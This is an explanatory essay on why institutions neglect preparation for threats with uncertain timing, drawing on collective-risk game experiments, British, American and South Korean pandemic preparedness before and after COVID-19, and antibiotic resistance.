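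Under a 1990s pension reform, for example, Canada's federal and provincial governments raised contributions from under 6% of covered earnings to 9.9% by 2003, so that the system would have a larger fund when the baby boomers retired. But pensions are an easy case in one respect, because demographers can forecast the number of pensioners decades ahead. When a threat has no known date, leaders can much more easily doubt that an investment will be worthwhile.

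Bussell (2025), in *Shocks and Politics*, similarly argues that governments prepare for natural hazards when ruling elites have a motive and the state is capable of doing the work. She adds that past exposure to hazards can help create that motive. Leaders may learn from a disaster even if voters don't, which would reconcile her argument with the finding that exposure did not change what American voters wanted.

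### Why firms hold back

Many managers have to report profits every three months. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed 401 financial executives and found that 78% would give up some of their company's economic value to make earnings smoother, although most would accept only a small sacrifice. To meet an earnings target, 80% would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% would delay a new project even if that cost the company a little value.

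These are executives' statements about what they would do, but some evidence suggests that executives do behave this way. The economist Stephen Terry reported in 2023 that research spending grew more slowly at firms that had just met analysts' profit forecasts, and that managers who just missed them were paid less. Neither study covered protection against rare disasters. Managers are probably more tempted to cut that protection, because a manager who skips it for a disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 95% chance of getting through five years without harm.

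Firms can also have sound financial reasons to leave prevention unfunded. Suppose a company worth 50 has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would do 1,000 of damage to other people, and could remove the risk for 5 a year. The expected damage is 10 a year, so the precaution is worthwhile for society. But the company can't lose more than the 50 it is worth, so its own expected loss is only 0.5 a year, and it does better by doing nothing. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. The problem is worst for the largest disasters, and having patient shareholders would not solve it.

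Protection that also benefits competitors creates a similar gap. If one of ten firms on a shared network pays 10 for an upgrade that saves each of them 3, the group saves 30 but the firm that paid saves only 3. Its rivals get the same saving without paying, so they can charge lower prices. A rule that makes every firm upgrade at once removes this disadvantage, which is one reason a firm that would not act alone might want regulation. Free-riding of this kind also appears in laboratory experiments. A related problem undermines the market for new antibiotics, where everyone gains if doctors hold a new drug in reserve but its maker earns little.

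### Warnings that no one owns

Sometimes a warning never reaches anyone who could fund a response. In *Predictable Surprises* (2004), Bazerman and Watkins blame inaction partly on psychological biases and interest groups that benefit from delay, but also on organisations that scatter information among departments. One of their main examples is the attacks of 11 September 2001.

In July 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix warned headquarters in a memo that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools, and proposed making a list of the schools. The memo was addressed to the managers of two headquarters units, but neither saw it until after the attacks, according to *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004). In August, agents in Minneapolis who knew nothing of the memo arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student whose behaviour had alarmed his instructors.

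The 9/11 Commission did not believe that prompt action on the memo would have uncovered the plot, though it thought such action might have led the FBI to take Moussaoui's case more seriously. Still, the agent who saw the danger could not order the search himself, and no one at headquarters had to answer him.

Disaster prevention may have the same problem on a larger scale. *Experts and the politics of disaster prevention*, a blog post about the work of Gilens and colleagues, suggests that politicians neglect prevention partly because it has no generally recognised experts. Mendelberg replied that such experts exist and that FEMA may be the best-known source of them. Both claims could be right, since an agency can employ many experts whose advice nobody has to follow.

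Repeated false alarms may make people less willing to heed warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a higher share of past warnings had been false. But a 2019 study by JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues, which surveyed more than 4,000 people in the American Southeast, found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether residents said they took shelter. False alarms may discourage people from responding less than forecasters fear.

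These studies cover households deciding whether to shelter, which takes them little effort. Officials who ask for money may face less forgiving listeners, as the CDC did when senators brought up swine flu in 1978. An agency that rightly acts on warnings with a 10% chance of coming true should expect nine false alarms for every real one. If it blames the people who raised those nine, its staff will learn to keep quiet until they are nearly certain, which is usually too late for a threat with a long lead time.

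## Does not knowing the date make groups delay?

Often no government or firm can avert a slow threat alone, and each would rather the others paid. Researchers study this problem by having small groups play games for real money. In these games, an unknown deadline hasn't made people delay. If anything, they pay earlier. Not knowing how much they need to pay seems to do more damage.

### The collective-risk game

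Many of the experiments use a version of the collective-risk game, which the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008 to imitate climate negotiations. Six players start with 40 units of money each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared account. If the account holds at least 120 units at the end, the players keep whatever they have left. If it holds less, they all risk losing what they kept, and in the harshest version the chance of that is 90%.

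If everyone gives 20 units, the group meets the target and each player keeps 20. If nobody gives anything, each player has a 10% chance of keeping 40, which is worth 4 on average. Everyone therefore gains if the group succeeds, but a player gains most if the other five meet the target without that player's help.

Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012) report in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* that most groups in the original experiment narrowly missed the target. When the risk was high, players tended to leave their payments to the second half of the game. Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2013) suggest in *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* that such players may hope others will cover the cost, or may fear wasting money on a group that will fail anyway. Hilbe and colleagues also simulated a population in which successful strategies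 spread. When missing the target was certain to cost everything, players in a two-round game were twice as likely to pay in the second round as in the first. Larger groups also failed more often.

A group can't safely plan to act at the last minute if it doesn't know when the threat will arrive. In simulations by Abou Chakra, Bumann and colleagues (*Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*, 2018), waiting was the better strategy only if players knew when the loss might come and could remove the risk completely. Otherwise, players who contributed early did better.

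### When players don't know the end

*Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of an unknown end on 246 people in Brussels, mostly students. It kept the target of 120 and the 90% risk but didn't mention climate change. Some groups knew that the game would last ten rounds. For the others, the computer rolled a virtual die after each round from round 8 (low uncertainty) or round 6 (high uncertainty) to decide whether the game ended. Players knew these odds and that the game would last ten rounds on average.

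| | Known end | Low uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest possible last round | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Chance of ending after each round from then on | – | 1 in 3 | 1 in 5 |
| Groups that met the target | 8 of 12 | 9 of 14 | 7 of 15 |
| Players in successful groups who gave exactly 20 | 44% | 31% | 19% |
| Players in successful groups who gave less than 20 | 19% | 24% | 31% |

The average game length was a poor guide for planning because a few very long games pulled it up. A group that aimed to finish in round 10 would have had a 56% chance of running out of time under low uncertainty and a 59% chance under high uncertainty.

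Players seem to have understood this. When the end was uncertain, people gave more in the first five rounds, and successful groups reached the target by about round 8, rather than only in the last round as they did when the end was known. Round 8 was always soon enough under low uncertainty, but under high uncertainty a group on the same schedule had a 36% chance of running out of time. Fernández Domingos and colleagues think players hesitated to pay even faster because they couldn't be sure that others would do the same.

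The success rate fell from 67% with a known end to 47% under high uncertainty, but chance alone would produce differences this large between the three conditions about half the time. Bad luck may explain part of the gap, because only seven of the fifteen high-uncertainty groups were still playing in round 8, when nine or ten would be expected on average. The experiment can't rule out a large effect either, because a rough 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from −17 to 57 percentage points.

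Players also shared the cost less equally when the end was uncertain. More of them gave less than their fair share, and others made up the difference. In successful groups with an uncertain end, players gave more after rounds in which the others had given more. Groups that failed, and groups with a known end, showed no such clear pattern. Matching others' contributions may have helped groups succeed, but this correlation doesn't establish that it did.

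Luistro Jonsson and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperation in the face of disaster*, used a threat more like a constant hazard rate. They had 884 people in Sweden and the Philippines play in groups of four for twenty rounds. In the main versions, each round had a 10% or 40% chance of a check. If a check came and the group had given less than 60 of its 80 units that round, it lost everything it had earned so far. People gave 27% more under this threat than in groups that faced no disaster, and their giving rose over time. Giving did not differ significantly between the 10% and 40% versions. The study had no comparison groups facing a disaster with a known date, so it shows only that people will contribute to avert an undated threat.

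### Not knowing how much is enough

Cooperation is much more fragile when players don't know the target. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 German students play a different game in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever bought it. If the group bought too few chips, everyone lost about €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but the pledges weren't binding.

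When players knew that the group needed 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. Half of these groups didn't know exactly how large the loss would be, but they did no worse than the others. When players knew only that the group needed between 100 and 200 chips, with every number equally likely, none of the 20 groups avoided the loss. Average purchases fell from just over 150 chips to just under 80.

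The choice facing a single player explains the difference. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have bought 15 chips each. A player who buys the last 15 spends €6, gets €0.75 back and avoids losing €15, so buying is worthwhile. But if nobody else buys any, one player can't reach 150 alone and does best to buy none. This is a coordination problem, because the group can settle on either outcome. Everyone prefers the one in which they all pay, so they mainly need to trust each other to pay.

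If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, each chip beyond the first 100 cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the €0.05 return, an expensive chip brings its buyer €0.20 but costs €1. It brings the ten players €2 in total, so the group would do best to buy all 200. But each player does better by not buying expensive chips, whatever the others do, which makes this a prisoners' dilemma. If everyone reasons this way, the group can't get past 100 chips, so even the cheap ones don't reduce the chance of disaster.

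Players also broke their pledges more often when they didn't know the threshold. More than three-quarters bought fewer chips than they had pledged, compared with 2% of players who knew it.

The same reasoning predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. If the possible thresholds span R chips, one more chip cuts the chance of disaster by 1/R. Buying it is worthwhile only if X/R + b is at least c, where X is the loss from disaster, b is the chip's return to the buyer and c is its price. R can therefore be at most X/(c − b), which in this game is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

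In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested ranges on both sides of that limit. With a range of 145–155, four of ten groups bought enough to be certain of avoiding the loss, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. With a range of 140–160, all ten groups suffered the loss. The results for the known threshold and the 100–200 range match those from 2012, so they appear to come from the same groups and don't count as a replication.

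An uncertain threshold still prompts more action than no threshold. In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg report that groups bought 77 chips on average when the threshold for disaster was uncertain, and 49 when there was no disaster to avoid.

In Luistro Jonsson and colleagues' game, people gave more when the threshold could be anywhere from 50 to 70 units than when it was always 60. This seems like an exception, but it fits the theory because the range was narrow and players could lose all their earnings. In that game, contributing towards the top of the range is in a player's own interest once they have about 30 units to lose, which a cooperative player earns in a round or two.

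### Can an early warning repair cooperation?

If a narrow range makes cooperation possible, scientists might help by narrowing it as a threat approaches. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people at an Australian university. Participants played the six-player, ten-round game with $40 each, but they could make proposals and pledges, and groups that missed the target always lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups received an unexpected warning at the start of round 6 that narrowed the range of possible targets.

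| What players knew about the target | Average total given | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124 | 61% |

The narrow warning clearly raised giving in the second half of the game. It also seemed to improve the chance of avoiding the loss, from 42% to 61%, but with only ten groups in each condition, this difference could be random. The wide warning had no significant effect on giving. Groups gave a little more, but their chance of success could still fall slightly because the warning ruled out low targets that they might otherwise have met by luck.

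Even after the narrow warning, most groups took a large risk to save a little money. Giving $22 each would have made them safe, but only two of the ten groups gave that much. Most aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, which left a 50% chance of losing.

The warning also came early enough to be useful, since a group that had given nothing by round 6 could still have raised $120 in the remaining five rounds. A real warning may come when less time is left than a response needs. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that the best way to learn where a threshold lies is to get closer to it, and by then it may be too late to stop.

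For this reason, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend agreements that punish those who don't contribute, as the Montreal Protocol does with trade restrictions. In their game with the 100–200 range, a fine of just over €0.80 for each unbought expensive chip would make it worthwhile for every player to buy them all.

### From students to states

The experiments suggest that not knowing the date does less harm than not knowing how much protection is enough. A plausible reason is that players who don't know the date but do know the target still know their fair share and can see that the group may fail without it. But the evidence comes from separate experiments with different rules and different amounts of uncertainty. In the Brussels experiment the deadline could come at most four rounds early, while in the Australian one the target could be anything from nothing to all the group's money. Institutions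 often know neither the date nor how much protection is enough, as with climate change, pandemics and advanced AI.

Most of the players were students, and those in Brussels could lose at most €30. They spent their own money, answered to no voters or shareholders, and had equal resources. They also knew the exact odds, which real forecasters disagree about. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* (2024) notes that some experiments found worse results when players didn't know how likely each threshold was, while others found no significant difference.

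The Brussels game removed most of the usual reasons for delay. Players earned no interest by waiting and could learn nothing new about the threat except that the game hadn't ended. Their payments counted immediately, so there was no lead time. They also knew that the game would end within minutes, because each late round had a one in five or one in three chance of being the last. A government facing a threat with a 3% chance of arriving each year can save money by waiting, and will probably leave office before the threat arrives. The experiments therefore show that an unknown date isn't enough by itself to make people delay, but they don't show that governments will act early on undated threats.

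## How did governments prepare for a pandemic they expected?

Long before COVID-19, governments knew that another pandemic would come. In February 2017 the British prime minister, Theresa May, noted at a meeting of ministers that pandemic flu was the greatest risk the country faced. There had also been an outbreak or a scare every few years since 2003. Each one brought reviews, plans and new money, but most of the effort faded afterwards. According to *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* (Kim, 2022), the biosecurity scholar Richard Danzig called the American version of this pattern "punctuated evolution", because policy changed only when an outside shock forced decision-makers to act.

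### Four alarms

In 2003 a previously unknown coronavirus spread from China to more than two dozen countries. The disease, SARS, killed nearly 800 people before health workers stopped it by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. Two years later the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) revised the International Health Regulations, which oblige countries to report dangerous outbreaks. The new version also gave countries until 2012 to build laboratories and response teams. Only about a fifth reported meeting the deadline, and there was no penalty for missing it.

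Britain's record is the easiest to follow because of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024). The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, could compel officials to hand over documents. Britain had only one confirmed case of SARS, but an exercise in June 2003 drew officials' attention to contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and care homes. In 2005 the Health Protection Agency reported that other countries had controlled SARS without a vaccine, an effective treatment or a rapid test, and that Britain had too few spare staff for a long outbreak. In January 2020 Britain still had no system for tracing or quarantining large numbers of people.

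By 2005 attention had moved to H5N1, a bird flu that had killed about half of the people known to have caught it. That November President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a flu pandemic, about fifteen times what Ford had sought for swine flu in 1976, after adjusting for inflation. Congress provided about $6.1 billion by the following summer. Much of it paid for antiviral drugs and for factories that could grow vaccine in cells instead of eggs, which was expected to be faster. These investments offered protection mostly against flu.

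A flu pandemic did come in 2009, from a different strain, and it was mild for most people. American officials handed out about 85 million respirator masks from the national stockpile and mostly didn't replace them. Deirdre Hine's official review in Britain found the response "proportionate and effective", but warned that a more severe pandemic would probably have overwhelmed public health staff sooner. Hallett thinks the mild pandemic gave British governments a false sense of security.

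The Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2013 killed more than 11,000 people. Congress approved $5.4 billion in December 2014, largely for the emergency response. Governments and charities later founded the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations to develop vaccines in advance, and in 2018 the WHO and the World Bank created a Global Preparedness Monitoring Board. According to CIDRAP's *Report proposes new framework to prepare for future pandemics*, the board warned in its first report, in September 2019, that the world wasn't prepared.

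After treating three Ebola patients, Britain opened four two-bed centres for dangerous airborne diseases. Hallett regards this as a success for a small outbreak but finds that officials never properly considered whether the country could handle a large one.

### Exercises that found the gaps

In February 2016 British officials used Exercise Alice to rehearse an outbreak of MERS, a deadlier relative of SARS. The scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 cases with about 650 contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its MERS outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a briefing paper on the South Korean outbreak and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and officials completed neither the briefing paper nor the comparison.

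Exercise Cygnus, that October, was much larger. For three days more than 950 people from government departments, the health service, local services and prisons acted out the seventh week of a flu pandemic that would kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. The organisers drew 22 detailed lessons and concluded that Britain's preparations were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

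Ministers met to discuss pandemic flu in February 2017, but nobody mentioned that conclusion. They set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to finish the work by early 2018. The ministers' committee never met again. The board didn't meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while civil servants were preparing for a possible no-deal Brexit. In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete.

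Brexit explains only part of the delay. The official in charge of emergency planning had complained in August 2017 that the health department was committing too few resources, and the board had missed its deadline before it stopped meeting. Hallett concludes that the work would have run late anyway. Two former ministers told her that the no-deal preparations had helped, because they left the government with about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy.

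The American health department ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019. Its scenario was a flu from China that infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. Participants couldn't agree which federal agency was in charge, and found that the country couldn't quickly make enough masks and other supplies. Officials drafted their report in October, about three months before the first American case of COVID-19, so there was little time to act on it.

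Britain had more than three years between Cygnus and the pandemic. Officials had enough time to finish the work, since meeting the original deadline would have left almost two years to spare. The government's own staff had identified the gaps before the pandemic, so this criticism doesn't depend on hindsight.

### A plan for the wrong disease

Even if Britain had applied every lesson from Cygnus, it would have been ready mainly for flu. Its only pandemic strategy, from 2011, planned for a flu that made half the population ill and killed 2.5% of those people, which is 837,500 deaths in a population of 67 million. In 2019 many people at home and abroad thought Britain was among the best-prepared countries in the world.

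The UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011 said that stopping a new virus from spreading would almost certainly be impossible. It therefore planned to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. It included no plans for mass testing or lockdowns, and the Treasury had no plan for supporting an economy in which most people had to stay at home. Officials had described the strategy as "ready for flu, ready for anything". The government virtually abandoned it when COVID-19 arrived.

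Flu was a sensible first guess, since it had caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. Officials had also been warned about other diseases. In 2017 the WHO listed SARS and MERS among the diseases that most urgently needed research, and the next year it added "Disease X", to stand for a pathogen nobody had yet identified. Patrick Vallance, the UK government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to early 2023, later told the UK Covid-19 inquiry that no country can keep a specific response ready for every possible disease. It can instead build general capabilities, such as laboratories that can quickly expand their testing.

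Matt Hancock, the health secretary from 2018 to 2021, told Hallett that planning for the wrong disease was a smaller mistake than planning to deal with a disaster instead of preventing one. Hancock had an interest in blaming a policy he inherited, and he had been in charge of it for 18 months when the pandemic began. But he has a point, because a coronavirus plan with the same aim would also have lacked mass testing and quarantine.

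Britain had a programme that used testing, tracing and isolation against diseases like SARS and MERS, but it could handle only small numbers of patients. The flu strategy covered the whole population but didn't try to stop transmission. Hallett found that neither approach suited COVID-19, and that no one could adequately explain why officials had kept the two so separate.

### Did the best-prepared countries do better?

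In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, and Johns Hopkins University published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries partly on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first and Britain second, but both then recorded far more COVID-19 deaths per person than many lower-scoring countries.

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found that a country's score was not correlated with how quickly it detected COVID-19 or how many people died. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most later studies also concluded that the index had failed, and several found more deaths in countries with higher scores.

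The relationship between preparedness scores and deaths depends partly on when researchers counted. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed 20 European countries. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no relationship, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths (−0.55). The virus may have reached the richest and best-connected countries first, and vaccines may explain some of the later reversal. Both correlations are imprecise because the study covered only 20 countries.

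It also depends on how well countries count their dead. A country with good laboratories and registries records more of its deaths, so preparation can make its figures look worse. Rich countries also have older populations, who were much more likely to die of COVID-19. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* gives estimates for deaths in the first 300 days after each country's first case, allowing for national income:

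| How deaths were counted | Difference in death rate for a 10% higher score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 3% higher | 7% lower to 14% higher |
| Corrected for missing data | 7% lower | 17% lower to 4% higher |
| Corrected for missing data and age | 10% lower | 19% lower to no difference |

So the early verdict that the index was worthless was probably too harsh. But even the most favourable estimate is barely distinguishable from no effect, and the corrections rely on estimates of unrecorded deaths. The index also measured a country's capacity to respond without measuring whether its leaders would act in time. Its ranking was therefore a poor reason for Britain or the United States to feel safe.

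### South Korea after MERS

South Korea also had a plan before MERS. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* reports that after SARS, which barely affected the country, South Korea followed the WHO's advice and created a division for public health crises in 2007. In May 2015 a businessman came back from Bahrain with MERS and visited three hospitals, where no one suspected he had it. The disease wasn't yet on South Korea's legal list of infections. *Infectious disease-related laws* reports that government auditors later found that investigators had started late and stopped too early, without considering that the virus might spread within hospitals. In all, 186 people caught MERS and 38 died. Kim reports that five patients infected 153 of the others.

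The National Assembly set up a special committee that July. It held nine hearings, summoned hospital directors and doctors, and requested the audit. New laws allowed the health ministry to employ 30 disease investigators, provided for publishing patients' movements during an outbreak, and gave people in quarantine paid leave (Shin and Ki, 2026, *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea*).

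Another change let regulators approve a new test in an emergency within one to two weeks, instead of several months, according to *Experiences and Lessons Learned from COVID-19 Pandemic Management in South Korea*. They first used this power for MERS and Zika tests in August 2016, about fifteen months after South Korea's first MERS case.

South Korea confirmed its first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020, and it and the United States each approved a test on 4 February. Korean companies soon made enough kits for the country to test more than 20,000 people a day, according to *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development*, while American testing remained scarce.

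Kim traces this difference to the events that led to each country's emergency-approval law. The American law followed the anthrax letters of 2001, when health officials struggled to decide which drugs to give about 10,000 people who might have been exposed. Lawmakers designed and later revised it mainly to get medicines to many people after an attack. The South Korean law came from an outbreak that doctors had failed to diagnose.

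This can't fully explain the shortage of American tests, because the CDC's first kits were also faulty. But the theory fits what happened with vaccines, where the United States acted sooner. American regulators used their law to authorise COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020. The South Korean law covered only devices such as test kits, and vaccination there didn't begin until February 2021.

### Why did that trigger work?

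MERS did its damage inside South Korea, where it cost $2.6 billion in lost tourism alone and left people unsure for weeks which hospitals were safe. SARS had been a similar warning twelve years earlier, but it didn't do the same damage there, and the government responded with a new division and a general plan. Taiwan, which SARS did hit hard, also expanded testing and quarantine quickly in 2020. British officials learned about South Korea's MERS outbreak within months and discussed it in Exercise Alice, so they had much of the same information, but the public and parliament weren't demanding that someone fix the problem.

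The failure also had a clear remedy that was fairly easy to adopt. Investigators could show that undiagnosed patients had spread the disease, which pointed to faster testing. Medical experts were already recommending an American-style approval law in July 2015, and the government only had to add two clauses to existing regulations. Political scientists call this a policy window, a short period when a recognised problem, a ready solution and political support coincide. Zika then gave officials a reason to use the new power within a year.

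South Korea was also lucky. It had prepared for a coronavirus, and a coronavirus caused the next pandemic less than five years later, while people still remembered MERS. If the next pandemic had been a severe flu, stocks of antiviral drugs and fast vaccine production would have mattered more, and Britain's planning might have looked far-sighted. All three countries had prepared for threats similar to those they already had in mind. But South Korea's approach was less risky than Britain's because its investigators and quarantine rules would have been useful against many diseases.

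### Preparations in late 2026

On 20 May 2025 the WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO describes as the first of its kind. It isn't in force, because countries can't sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens. Under the proposal, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO 20% of the vaccines, drugs and tests they made during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

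Negotiators had aimed to finish the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing by May 2026, but now aim for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). In September 2026, delegates still disagreed about which pathogens the annex should cover and what a country must do when it detects one. After two weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefit sharing, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026).

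Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, written for the advocacy group Third World Network, that some delegations felt there was no reason to rush, given the stakes. They have a reasonable case, since a bad bargain would be hard to renegotiate. But the delay has little of the usual option value, because the negotiators are only waiting for each other to compromise, not to learn more about pandemics.

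The United States has gone further and left the WHO. President Donald Trump ordered the withdrawal in January 2025, and when it took effect a year later the WHO lost its largest government donor. In August 2025 the American health department also cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine development projects worth almost $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that these vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections. But companies had used the same technology to design, test and win approval for COVID-19 vaccines in under a year, so the cuts set back one of the few proven ways to produce a vaccine for a new virus faster.

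In October 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemic preparedness by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina voting against it (Cullinan, 2026, *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*). The declaration puts the shortfall in preparedness funding at $15 billion a year. A group of campaigners welcomed the declaration but complained that it contains "few concrete, measurable or time-bound commitments".

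The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) summarises the board's latest report, from May, which found that new initiatives had improved parts of preparedness but growing risks had offset those gains, leaving the world no safer. Development aid was falling to levels last seen in 2009. During the recent mpox emergency, vaccines took almost two years to reach affected low-income countries, compared with 17 months for COVID-19. The board asked governments to create a permanent body to monitor pandemic risk, because its own mandate ends this year.

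### What did COVID-19 change?

Governments have recorded more than 7 million deaths from COVID-19, and the true number is probably much higher. They have since built little lasting protection relative to the size of the disaster, and most of it is national. South Korea again has the clearest record. It made its disease control agency independent, raised the number of investigators in the health ministry from 30 to 100, and gave officials legal authority to buy vaccines still in development. In 2024 it passed a law to speed up the development and supply of medical products in an emergency, addressing the weakness COVID-19 had exposed.

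Britain has done some of what Hallett recommended. She called for a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, and the government held a large one, Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025. It's too early to say whether officials will treat its findings differently from those of Cygnus.

In these cases, protection lasted longer when nobody had to keep renewing it. South Korea still had the power to approve tests quickly in 2020 because it was written into regulations. The American mask stockpile needed new money after 2009, and Britain's readiness board needed ministers and officials to keep making time for it. Some measures adopted in response to COVID-19 don't need regular renewal, but international funding and vaccine research still depend on decisions that governments can reverse every year.

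The $15 billion shortfall is small compared with the likely cost of another pandemic. The British government expects COVID-19 to cost it more than £376 billion in public spending. If a pandemic that expensive has a 2.5% to 3.3% chance of arriving each year, Britain alone, with roughly 3% of the world's economy, should expect to lose £9 billion to £12 billion a year on average, about as much as the worldwide shortfall. At the lowest estimate of the yearly chance, about 0.6%, the expected loss is still more than £2 billion a year. Preparation wouldn't prevent all of that spending, but these figures also leave out the deaths.

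## Why has antibiotic resistance drawn so little action?

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (Fleming, 1945), that careless use could make bacteria resistant to the drug. He imagined a Mr X who buys penicillin for a sore throat and takes too little. The surviving bacteria are resistant and spread to his wife, who dies because the drug can no longer treat the infection. Fleming expected a time when anyone could buy penicillin in a shop and "the ignorant man may easily underdose himself", a passage quoted in ReAct's *The discovery of antibiotics*.

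Resistance comes from natural selection. Suppose one bacterium in ten million carries a gene that protects it from a drug. The drug kills the others, so the survivor no longer competes with them. If it divides every half hour, it can replace all ten million in about twelve hours, unless the immune system kills it first. Many bacteria can also pass resistance genes to other species. Antibiotics promote resistance even at correct doses, not just at the low doses Fleming worried about, and they also do so among the harmless bacteria that live in every patient. Each course of antibiotics therefore helps the person who takes it but makes the drug slightly less useful for everyone else.

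### A threat with no day of arrival

Whether and how quickly resistance develops depends on the drug and the bacterium. At one London hospital, the bacteriologist Mary Barber found that the share of *Staphylococcus aureus* samples resistant to penicillin rose from 14% in 1946 to 59% in 1948. But the streptococcus that causes most bacterial sore throats still responds to penicillin eighty years later. A drug usually keeps working for most patients long after it has begun to fail for some.

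For decades, relying on the next drug was a reasonable policy. Companies discovered most of today's antibiotic classes between the 1940s and the 1960s, and by about 1960 methicillin was available to replace penicillin against *Staphylococcus*. In 1961, British scientists reported bacteria resistant to methicillin. Few new classes have reached patients since the 1980s, but no single event showed that new drugs had stopped keeping up with resistance.

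The deaths are also spread across many illnesses, such as pneumonia, infected wounds and blood poisoning in newborns. Resistance contributes to about 35,200 deaths a year in Britain, according to *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025), a report by British MPs on the Public Accounts Committee. That is about 96 a day, but no particular day stands out. By contrast, 38 deaths from MERS in South Korea in 2015 led to parliamentary hearings and new laws within months. The British government classifies resistance as a "chronic risk", and the MPs warn that the country would struggle to scale up its efforts in an emergency.

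### How many people does it kill?

Doctors rarely record resistance as a cause of death, so researchers have to estimate the number. The best-known estimate comes from a 2014 review for the British government by the economist Jim O'Neill, which put deaths at 700,000 a year and said they could reach 10 million a year by 2050. The 10 million figure came from a scenario in which resistance rose sharply and infections doubled. In 2016 the epidemiologist Marlieke de Kraker and colleagues objected that the review had applied European data on bloodstream infections to the whole world, and that its scenario wasn't a forecast. But people often repeat the figure as a forecast. For example, *A new model for evaluating and purchasing antimicrobials in the UK*, from NICE, the body that assesses medicines for the National Health Service (NHS), says deaths are "predicted" to reach 10 million if nobody acts.

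The Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance (GRAM) project has since produced more careful estimates from hundreds of millions of patient and laboratory records. It counts a death as "attributable" to resistance if the patient would have survived had the same infection responded to drugs, and as "associated" with resistance if the patient would have survived with no infection at all. Associated deaths include the attributable ones.

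| Year | Attributable deaths | Associated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.06 million | 4.78 million |
| 2019 | 1.27 million | 4.95 million |
| 2021 | 1.14 million | 4.71 million |
| 2050 (forecast) | 1.91 million | 8.22 million |

The 2019 figures come from GRAM's first study, published in 2022, and the others from its second, published in 2024. The forecast for attributable deaths in 2050 is about a fifth of O'Neill's figure, although the two cover different diseases. The forecast total for 2025 to 2050 is 39.1 million deaths, with a range of 33 million to about 46 million, according to EconoTimes' *WHO Finds AMR Plans Lag as Study Projects 39.1 Million Deaths* (2026).

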